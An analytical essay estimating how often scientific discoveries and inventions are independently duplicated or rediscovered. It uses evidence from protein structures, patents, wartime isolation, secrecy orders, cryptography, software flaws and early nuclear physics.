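The best census of duplicated discoveries comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, so duplication is fairly easy to identify. Journals require researchers to deposit a structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish it. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until publication, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper appears, so it includes finished projects that never reached a journal.

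In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates to find races, in which two or more teams independently deposited the same or a very similar protein before any could see the others' work. They found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, just under 5 per cent of the 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017. The chance that a rival scooped a finished project was 2.9 per cent, close to the figure derived from Hagstrom's survey.

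In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, solved the same complex of two proteins. The Leiden team collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before the Irvine team, but deposited its structure in April 2013, a week after Irvine did. Irvine published first. The Leiden team learned of this while its own paper was under review, and wrote that the Irvine team's arrangement of the two proteins was "essentially identical with ours".

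The 2.9 per cent figure understates how often discoveries are duplicated. It covers only teams that had finished. Among the projects with the necessary dates, rivals scooped 979 teams that had deposited a structure and another 1,778 that had collected their data but not yet deposited. Teams that gave up before depositing don't appear. Hill and Stein also excluded near ties, including pairs of papers that a journal published together, although these are some of the clearest multiples.

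The share of projects in a race also depends on which projects are counted. Many of the 67,297 projects were further studies of proteins whose structure was already public, so nobody could have scooped them. In *Race to the Bottom*, a companion paper on the quality of rushed research, Hill and Stein (2025) counted only the first structure of each protein and found that 7 per cent were in a race, compared with 3 per cent of all structures.

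For about one new structure in fourteen, another team had already finished when the first team's result came out. The losing team's structure became public a little over four months later on average, so if the winner had abandoned the project, the delay would have been a matter of months. For the other thirteen, a rival may have been a year behind or there may have been none, and this count doesn't show which.

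Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a promising finished project was to be scooped before publication. The average answer was 27 per cent, but the measured rate was 8.1 per cent even in the most comparable cases, papers in leading journals. Merton had taken scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence that rivals were usually close behind. The structural biologists overestimated the risk by a factor of about three, although Hill and Stein allow that the respondents may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap.

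### Shared words and shared citations

Outside structural biology it is harder to tell whether two papers report the same thing. Painter and colleagues, whose 2020 study Clancy describes, compared the technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine. They looked for terms in papers from 2007 to 2011 that had not appeared in papers from 1991 to 2006. Of 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197, or 5.6 per cent, had first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. New terms in this field often come with ideas borrowed from other fields, so two papers that introduce the same term in the same year may have borrowed the same idea independently.

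They may also have the same author, which the count doesn't correct for, and Clancy guesses that the true figure is nearer 2 or 3 per cent. The method can also miscount when two authors use one word for different ideas or describe one idea in different words, and it leaves out duplicates that appear a year later. Only five of the terms both came from several people at once and remained in use in every later year.

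Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, looked for pairs of papers that later papers repeatedly cite side by side, in the same parenthesis. Papers cited this way probably share credit for one discovery. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard explains that he also measured how alike the papers in each pair are, for example by comparing their texts and publication dates, so that other researchers can set their own threshold for calling them twins.

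Bikard meant the collection as a research tool, and it is a poor basis for estimating how often discoveries are duplicated. PubMed held 29.3 million papers, which gives about 0.04 pairs per hundred papers, but most papers could not have qualified. Each paper in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three papers citing both had to be available in full text. If one paper in ten met these conditions, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent, and if one in a hundred did, almost 4 per cent. Clancy concludes that the true rate is probably well below 3 per cent, but this holds only if clearly more than one paper in a hundred qualified. As Hill and Stein point out, the method also misses duplicates when later authors cite only one of the papers or when the second team never published.

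### Patents

Until 2013 American law gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same thing, the patent office decided who had been first in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (cited by Clancy) collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides these by the roughly 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012, when the disputed applications were probably filed. The result is 0.02 per cent, about a hundredth of the rate he takes from the studies of papers.

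He counts every decision as a true duplicate, although the office ruled in 3.5 per cent of them that the claims did not conflict. But the count probably misses far more duplicates than it wrongly includes, because an interference could arise only if both inventors applied and an examiner noticed the overlap. An inventor who never applied because he heard that a competitor was ahead does not appear in these records.

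Patent examiners also reject applications when an earlier patent already covers the invention. Clancy uses these rejections to estimate how often people later reinvent a patented invention. Cotropia and Schwartz examined 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners had used about 14 per cent of them to reject a later application for lack of novelty. Many such rejections affect only some of the claims, and the applicant still gets a patent by narrowing them. In another large sample, 56 per cent of applications received a novelty objection and 32 per cent failed. If every failure were due to lack of novelty, 57 per cent of the applications that received an objection would have failed because of it. Multiplying 14 per cent by 57 per cent gives an estimate that 8 per cent of patents are reinvented over a decade, or about 0.8 per cent a year.

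Clancy puts little weight on this number because it leaves out people who searched the records, found the earlier patent and stopped, and includes people who knew of the earlier invention but changed it too little. A rule change in 2000 gives some idea of how many applicants were simply unaware of the earlier invention. The office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent. Lück and colleagues found that this reduced the number of later applications overlapping with pending ones by only 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap therefore came from applicants who could have found the earlier invention or already knew of it.

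Even honest duplicates may not be independent. Kang and Bekkers (2022), in *The determinants of parallel invention*, studied the engineers who develop the technical standards for mobile phone networks. They linked 939 participants from 53 firms, who attended 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010, to their patents. Engineers from different firms were more likely to patent similar inventions if the firms had received the same information at a meeting. The effect was stronger if the inventors had attended in person, which raised the likelihood by a factor of up to about five, to as much as 2.3 percentage points. A firm that left these meetings might therefore prevent some of its rivals' inventions as well as its own, because the rivals would no longer hear its engineers' ideas, so a simple count of duplicates would make the firm look easier to replace than it was.

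### Major inventions

Most patents cover minor improvements, and the results differ for major inventions. Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, examined inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to non-incremental inventions with profound, global and lasting effects. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), he concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common", as quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike*.

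Potter gives two explanations for duplicated inventions. First, many people think of the same uses for a new possibility. Electricity suggested signals, motors and lights to many inventors, and the steam engine suggested steam-powered vehicles. Second, important problems attract many people. Mine lamps caused fires, so many inventors designed safety lamps. Their designs tended to be alike because they had the same materials and techniques to choose from.

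This sample is better than the lists of multiples because inventions were put on the timeline for their effects, not for having several inventors. It still can't give a rate for inventions in general, since the timeline includes only those that seem important in hindsight. Potter's explanation is also about the ideas behind inventions, which he calls in some sense obvious. A count of ideas will find more duplicates than a count of working devices. Far more people thought of electric lighting, for example, than made a usable lamp.

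### From duplication to rediscovery

Clancy converts the share of discoveries that someone else makes at about the same time into a yearly rediscovery rate. Suppose a project takes a year, and there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that a rival will publish first. If the researcher drops the idea and the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent in every later year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.97^20 to 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 per cent.

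The first four rows of the table use Clancy's figures, and the other four change his assumptions.

| Assumed rediscovery rate | Chance that nobody finds the idea within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.8% a year, from patent rejections | 85% |
| 2–3% over a two-year project | 74–82% |
| 2–3% a year | 54–67% |
| 10% a year, for an important idea | 12% |
| 2.5% a year at first, falling by a tenth each year | 80% |
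| 2.5% a year at first, rising by a tenth each year | 22% |
| 16% a year for one idea in ten, 1% for the rest | 74% overall |
| 2.9% every four months | 17% |

The result depends heavily on whether the rate stays constant. With a steady 2.5 per cent a year the chance would be 60 per cent, but a modest yearly rise or fall moves it to 22 or 80 per cent. There is some evidence that the rate for major inventions rises steeply once their preconditions are in place. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reports that Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have been made earlier, and that most could not. If that is right, the typical major invention appeared fairly soon after it became possible. But an AI system made these judgements in hindsight, and the sample contains only inventions that were eventually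 made. The post also names a few ideas that could have come much earlier, including randomised clinical trials.

In the seventh row, the rate of discovery varies between ideas. The average is still 2.5 per cent, but one idea in ten is popular and the rest are neglected. A popular idea has a 3 per cent chance of remaining undiscovered for 20 years, while a neglected one has an 82 per cent chance.

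The weakest step is using scooping as a stand-in for rediscovery. Scooping involves only people already working on the problem. Others might have taken it up later if the first result had never appeared, so the calculation may make rediscovery look too rare. The time period is also uncertain. Clancy treats the 2 to 3 per cent as the risk over a whole project, but Hill and Stein measured theirs only over the few months between deposit and publication. If rivals kept arriving at that pace, the yearly rate would be about 8 per cent, and an abandoned structure would have only a 17 per cent chance of staying unsolved for 20 years.

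That probably underestimates how long an idea can go undiscovered. Rival teams tend to work at around the same time, since a new technique or a newly interesting protein can attract several of them, and the pace may drop when they move on. Some of the other structures in the archive may have had no rival teams. For structural biology, the 20-year figure could reasonably lie anywhere between Clancy's range and 17 per cent. Nobody has measured it directly, because that would require discoveries that one team made and kept secret for years.

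### Important ideas have more discoverers

Clancy's figure of 10 per cent a year for important ideas is an illustration, not a measurement, but several studies support the assumption that important ideas attract more rivals. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on structures involved in a race averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a result, even after he allowed for how much they published. Patents that examiners used to reject later applications were more valuable on several measures, including whether their owners paid to renew them.

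None of this shows that importance drew the rivals. A race may itself attract attention to a protein, and a valuable patent is more likely to have imitators who know about it. Hill and Stein therefore estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. They trained a statistical model to predict how well cited the eventual paper would be, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. The predictions accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rankings, so they captured importance only partly.

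More than 10 per cent of the structures with the highest predicted citations were in races, compared with less than 6 per cent of those with the lowest. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of about 60 per cent. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein varied how important a hypothetical project seemed, and scientists in several fields expected more competition when the project seemed more important.

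The effect is real but smaller than one might expect from the famous cases. Even among the most promising proteins, nearly nine in ten first structures had no rival team finishing at about the same time. But the number of teams interested in a protein varies much more than the share of close finishes. Clancy notes that the most popular group of similar proteins in these data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If one team dropped out, a protein studied by so many others would very probably still be solved soon.

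The federally funded structural genomics groups set out to solve the structures of a wide range of proteins, to represent the possible shapes. They published papers on only about 20 per cent of their structures, while other scientists published papers on more than 80 per cent of theirs. This suggests there are many structures that scientists competing for credit have little reason to pursue.

An idea is likely to have many potential discoverers if people can see in advance that it would matter, the question is already well defined, and many teams have the tools to answer it. A protein from a newly discovered virus meets all these conditions, as did the safety lamp once mine fires were a recognised problem. An idea has few potential discoverers if nobody is asking the question, or if reaching it takes an unusual combination of knowledge. Independent discoverers are also more likely to arrive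 at the same main point than the same details.

Clancy thinks that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Such an idea can change a field as much as one that many researchers were pursuing, but few people work on it because it looks like a minor problem beforehand. If the only researcher pursuing it gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries.

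## What happened when exchange was cut or findings were kept secret

War, closed borders and secrecy laws have created something close to an experiment on how soon others repeat a hidden discovery, though nobody has run one deliberately. Researchers can compare what people on each side of the barrier went on to find.

### Science divided by the First World War

The First World War split most of Western science into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies, and the boycott formally ended only in June 1926. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached the Harvard library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between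 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930. They sorted each paper's references to recent research by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, another country in the same First World War camp, or the enemy camp. After 1914, the share of references to enemy research fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share to home research, a decline of about 85 per cent from its prewar level. The share to foreign research from the same camp fell by only about 7 points.

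Iaria and colleagues found that citations to recent enemy research fell, while citations to enemy papers from before the war did not. This suggests that scientists had not seen the recent work. If they had mainly been refusing to cite the enemy out of hostility, citations to the older papers would have fallen too.

The two camps also began to work on different topics. Iaria and colleagues compared paper titles using a program that learns which words belong to the same subject, so that a title containing "manifold" counts as close to one containing "topology". For each paper they found the most similar recent title from its home country and the most similar from the enemy camp. After 1914 the similarity to enemy titles fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to the similarity to home titles. This relative similarity began to recover in the 1920s but did not reach its prewar level until 1930.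 Papers from neutral countries did not diverge in this way.

Both camps started from the same prewar literature. If that had been enough to lead them to the same problems, their topics should have stayed close for some years after the journals stopped arriving. Instead, the topics drifted apart during the war, so much of the earlier similarity must have come from scientists reading one another's latest work. Some multiples therefore depend on exchange between rivals, as they did among the telephone engineers Kang and Bekkers studied.

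This does not establish that the two camps made different discoveries. A title describes a paper's subject, and German and American chemists could have reached the same important result through papers on rather different subjects. War work may also have contributed to the divergence. It hardly changes when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, who did the most weapons research, but scientists in other fields did war work too.

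Isolation also made scientists less productive. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' frontier citations were to research from the future enemy camp, mostly from Germany. American biologists relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 per cent.

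This limits what we can learn about restraint from the war. When one team withholds one result, other scientists can still use the rest of the literature to reach it. The scientists of 1914 lost access to a whole body of work at once, so they probably took longer to duplicate any particular enemy discovery than they would have if only that discovery had been missing.

### Soviet and American mathematics

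The separation between Soviet and Western mathematicians lasted much longer. In 1936 a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals. Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively at home and in Russian. For much of the time until 1990, the Soviet authorities read letters to and from foreigners and decided who could travel.

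Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted Soviet and American papers by field from 1984 to 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, so if the two communities had divided their effort in the same way, each field would have had about one Soviet paper for every three American ones. Instead, there were 1.4 Soviet papers for every American one in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics.

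Borjas and Doran attribute these differences mainly to history. Andrey Kolmogorov did important work on probability from the 1930s and for four decades attracted gifted students to Moscow, including Vladimir Arnold, who later founded a new branch of geometry. The United States had no equivalent of these two, and Americans did less in these areas than one would expect from the size of their mathematical community. John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed the topology of manifolds in the United States, and their students produced work that, according to Borjas and Doran, nobody replicated in the Soviet Union. Money and politics also mattered, because Soviet mathematicians had less equipment for computer science, and statistics was politically dangerous since it meant handling sensitive data.

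A defender of inevitability can reply that the preconditions differed, since a country without computers would not be expected to lead in computer science. This reply is weaker for Kolmogorov's school. Merton counted the attention of enough investigators among the preconditions, and here that attention depended on where one exceptional person happened to work. If the preconditions include such accidents, the claim that discoveries are inevitable once their preconditions exist becomes nearly empty, because any discovery that nobody made can be explained by a lack of attention.

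The best-known story from the end of the separation is about Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. Around 1990 he asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy reasonably takes this as a sign that discoveries on one side could remain unknown on the other for decades. However, Diaconis said that he and Reshetikhin would be able to solve the problem together, so the Soviets had relevant methods but not necessarily the answer. A 20-year wait also does not imply a very low rediscovery rate. At a constant rate of 14 per cent a year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of waiting that long, and people tend to tell stories about the longest waits.

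The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even for papers written before the Soviet collapse, the share was about 40 per cent higher than the earlier trend would predict. American mathematicians evidently found useful work there that they had not been using. Some of it had been available in English, since American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, but readers had overlooked it. Space scientists also overlooked translated work. In January 1962, NASA announced that a satellite launched the previous August had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had found the belt about two years earlier, in 1959, and translated journals had reported it in 1960 and 1961.

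Both sides also clearly made some of the same important discoveries. Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union independently showed, in papers from 1971 and 1973, that a fast method for any one of certain search problems would give a fast method for a huge class of others. This result is now central to computer science.

Taken literally, the 2 to 3 per cent rates from whole fields imply that most Soviet ideas should have been unknown in the United States after decades of complete isolation. Clancy notes that this is hard to reconcile with how little the total number of mathematics papers and their citations changed after the isolation ended. Perhaps the most important ideas had crossed the border, or Americans had already found them independently. Borjas and Doran offer an explanation that doesn't depend on rediscovery. Jobs, journal space and readers' attention were limited,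 so arriving Soviet mathematicians displaced Americans who worked on the same subjects. The number of papers could then have stayed the same even if many of the ideas were new.

Clancy suggests a better test. Researchers could take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that did not reach the West and count how many had an American equivalent.

### Patents under secrecy orders

In July 1940 the US Congress let the patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who disobeyed risked losing the patent, and from 1941 also a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, on about one application in 25, in fields including radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and fuel production. On 30 November 1945 it lifted nearly all of them. Fewer than 800 remained, mostly on nuclear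 energy, where secrecy had begun before the United States entered the war.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could spend five years under an order, and one from the spring of 1945 only a few months. For applications filed in 1940 and 1941, an order delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, roughly doubling the usual wait. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead. Gross therefore compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and then checked whether the difference was larger for those filed early in the war. Gross excluded the patents of the atomic bomb project, which mostly stayed secret.

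Long secrecy reduced later work that built on an invention. Secret patents filed in 1945 were kept secret for less time than those filed in 1940. Among firms without government research contracts, the 1945 patents were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited by a later patent, after allowing for the usual differences between years. The gap was mainly in citations from patents filed three to four years after the secret one, and then faded. Gross calls this a missing generation of inventions, but found no sign that inventors had permanently forgotten the secret ones. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, probably because contractors could ask permission to share inventions with one another.

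Secrecy had a longer effect on the firms themselves. Firms whose wartime applications in a field often received secrecy orders were less likely to patent in that field afterwards, until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small firms and for those without a government customer. Gross can't be sure whether the firms invented less in these fields or just patented less. He thinks they probably invented less, because large firms changed less, and they are usually better placed to switch to trade secrets. If he is right, restrictions that lasted no more than five years altered what these firms worked on for at least fifteen. A temporary halt can therefore lower the rediscovery rate even after it ends, by sending potential discoverers to other fields.

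The orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross identified 1,143 word roots that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and mid-1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He looked for these words in the full text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed higher for at least ten years. In the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, terms from secret patents were almost absent in 1944 and 1946 but had caught up by 1949.

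This is evidence that secrecy delayed the spread of inventions, but it is weaker evidence that nobody else was making them. An engineer who independently built the same device would probably have given it another name, and might have received a secrecy order too. Citations could also have fallen because later inventors built on an independent version and cited that instead. Five years is too short to learn whether an invention would have stayed unknown for decades. The episode does show that a government can keep thousands of practical inventions out of circulation for several years, in wartime and with the threat of prison.

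### The American limits on stem cell funding

The limits on embryonic stem cell research that President George W. Bush announced in August 2001 were much milder. Scientists had first grown human embryonic stem cells in 1998. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. The federal government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed, but scientists could still create and study new lines with other money.

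Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate how much American research there would have been without the policy. They took the main stem cell papers published before it from a government report and traced the later papers that cited them. For comparison, they did the same with early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists discovered it at about the same time, and the policy did not affect it. They compared how the American share of follow-up work changed in the two fields after 2001. This removes influences common to both fields, such as the spread of research to more countries.

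American output of embryonic stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003, and recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign partners suffered less than purely American work. Furman and colleagues conclude, partly from conversations with scientists, that elite researchers found other funders and that collaboration gave Americans access to countries with looser rules.

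The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* sets out the argument that the policy increased stem cell funding worldwide, because American states, companies and philanthropists stepped in. Furman and colleagues' results are compatible with some replacement of this kind, but they measure American output relative to that of other countries. They don't show whether the world's stem cell research grew or shrank, or whether any particular discovery was delayed.

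This is still a good example of replaceability. The restriction applied to one funding source in one country, and scientists got around much of it within about three years. Furman and colleagues expected restrictions to work worst in cases like this, where the field was exciting, other funders were available, and most scientists disagreed with the reasons for the limits. Restraint that scientists believe in might last longer, since fewer of them would look for a way around it.

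### Cryptography found twice

Intelligence agencies have sometimes kept findings secret that outsiders later rediscovered. Because both discoveries have known dates, we can measure the time between them directly.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, thought of this in 1969 and argued in an internal report that it was possible, but he could not find a mathematical operation that would do it. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who joined the agency in 1973, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. His solution relied on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from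 their product. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a related way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

GCHQ published none of this until 1997. Meanwhile, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, along with a method of agreeing on a key that was essentially Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had read Diffie and Hellman's paper, found a method very close to Cocks's and published it in a journal in 1978.

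The other case is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by studying how differences between messages carry through to their encoded versions. A team at IBM knew of it by 1974, when designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. The team made the cipher resistant to the attack and, after discussions with the National Security Agency, kept the technique secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, then in Israel, published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about the technique.

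| Finding | In secret | In the open | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key cryptography | 1969 | 1976 | 7 years |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |

The first three intervals come from a single line of research, so they are not three separate measurements, but they do show how much a well-posed question matters. Ellis and his colleagues had gone about four years without a solution when someone described the problem to Cocks, who solved it in an evening. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman needed about a year after Diffie and Hellman published the question. The mathematics behind both solutions was some two centuries old. Few people outside the secret agencies had a reason to look for a solution until civilian computers began to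 exchange data.

Outsiders took longer to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, even though the Data Encryption Standard gave them a clue. Its design was public from the mid-1970s, though the reasons for its details were not, and academic cryptographers examined it closely for years. The delay was also useful, because the most widely used civilian cipher already had protection against the attack by the time anyone could publish it.

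We should expect known cases like these to have unusually short intervals. IBM and GCHQ disclosed their findings after outsiders had published equivalents, when secrecy had lost most of its value. An agency that has a technique nobody else has found still has a reason to keep it secret, and its finding cannot appear in the table. Nobody knows how many such findings there are, so we can't calculate an average interval from the known cases.

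### Undisclosed software flaws

Software flaws come closer to giving a rate of independent rediscovery. Someone who finds a flaw may keep it secret, and others examining the same software may find it too. Governments that keep such flaws secret need to know how likely this is, because a flaw that a rival has also found endangers their own citizens.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often people independently find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, studied about 200 flaws from a private collection and estimated that, after a year, other people had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of them. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 flaws reported in web browsers and other widely used software and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had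 a second independent finder within a year.

If the rates stayed constant, 56 per cent of the flaws in the RAND collection would still be unknown to the public after ten years, compared with 11 to 20 per cent at the rates Herr and his colleagues found.

The studies counted different things. The RAND estimate compares a private collection with public disclosures, so it misses any second finder who also kept quiet. It therefore understates rediscovery, although it may be a fair measure of how soon a secret becomes public. Herr and his colleagues used flaws reported to the software's makers, and their records could show two people reporting the same flaw.

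The flaws probably differed too. A flaw enters the public records only if someone finds and reports it, which favours flaws that are easy to find in popular software that many people examine. The owners of a private collection have reason to prefer flaws they expect others to miss. Neither sample represents all flaws, and the difference between them is what one would expect if rediscovery rates varied widely from flaw to flaw.

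Both estimates are higher than the 2 to 3 per cent a year that Clancy uses for an ordinary scientific idea. That is plausible, since the people searching are all examining the same program and have a clear idea of what counts as success. Both estimates also predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code for flaws, which have probably raised the rates.

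## Restraint in nuclear physics, from fission to the hydrogen bomb

Between 1939 and 1952, scientists in the United States argued several times about whether to hold back nuclear work they thought dangerous. They disagreed partly about how close others were to the same results. Historians can now check how close Germany and the Soviet Union were, because Allied investigators saved the German wartime reports and Russian archives opened in the 1990s.

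### Szilard's appeal

A nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split other nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began looking for a way to produce one in 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues disliked secrecy and thought a chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. At the end of 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin split uranium with neutrons. A chain reaction now seemed possible if each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons.

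*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what happened next from the physicists' letters and recollections. When Szilard, by then in New York, suggested secrecy, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris he believed was working on fission. He warned of extremely dangerous bombs and said that he would cable if the New York physicists agreed to withhold their results.

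By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers, but the Paris group had heard nothing more from Szilard and had just published in *Nature*. Weart found that no other laboratory was then doing a similar experiment, although both groups believed that physicists everywhere were working hard on the question. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey also overestimated their competition.

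The number of neutrons released per fission was still worth keeping secret. On 31 March Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that journals delay printing papers while laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged manuscripts. Physicists would still submit their papers as usual, to establish who had been first. Leading British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. Joliot-Curie declined in early April, and the Columbia physicists then published their results.

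Joliot-Curie believed in open science and thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees were promoting on their own. If others broke it, his group would lose the credit, and perhaps the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American press report had also wrongly claimed that the Washington group had announced the same result as his, so he had poor information about his rivals when he judged whether others would publish if he did not. Weart thinks that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

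On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The physicist George Thomson then warned the British government, and German physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Official uranium research began in both countries. The pact would have had to last only about five months, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war began in September. But German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves in that time, so the pact might at most have delayed the start of their programme somewhat.

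### Censorship without a censor

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing into 1940. The government's uranium committee left decisions about secrecy to them. Szilard withheld a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and he persuaded others to withhold theirs. They included Louis Turner at Princeton, who had predicted that a reactor could make a new element capable of fission, now called plutonium. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

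Protests over that paper helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a general system. Journal editors agreed to send papers on fission to his committee, which cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had already suggested paying young physicists for the sacrifice. These ideas addressed the worry about priority that had influenced Joliot-Curie.

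The war had also changed people's minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Within weeks American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results on fission, though no law required them to. The United States did not enter the war until about a year and a half later.

### The graphite measurement

The most famous result they withheld concerned graphite. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group,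 eventually took Szilard's side.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg estimated the same quantity and got a value two and a half times as high. The German programme concentrated on heavy water and never had enough of it. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the programme, later blamed Bothe's experiment for that choice. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

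Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject much of this story. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that both sides had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi's 1940 value was close to the modern one, but Park and colleagues think this was almost certainly an accident. When American physicists repeated the measurement in 1942, they got a value more than 60 per cent higher.

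Bothe's mistake about graphite and its correction were both multiples. In January 1941, within two weeks of each other, Fermi and Bothe each burned graphite and measured the ash to allow for impurities, and both found that it absorbed far too few neutrons to explain their results. Szilard suspected that some of the impurities had escaped during burning, and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen reached a similar explanation.

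The Germans lacked pure graphite. The Americans found a manufacturer that used an exceptionally pure raw material from a Pennsylvania oil company, and the government gave the work its highest production priority. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged the impurities in Bothe's sample but concluded that nobody could make purer graphite in practice. Steelmakers needed the coke used to make graphite, and the army now wanted only work that would soon help in the war.

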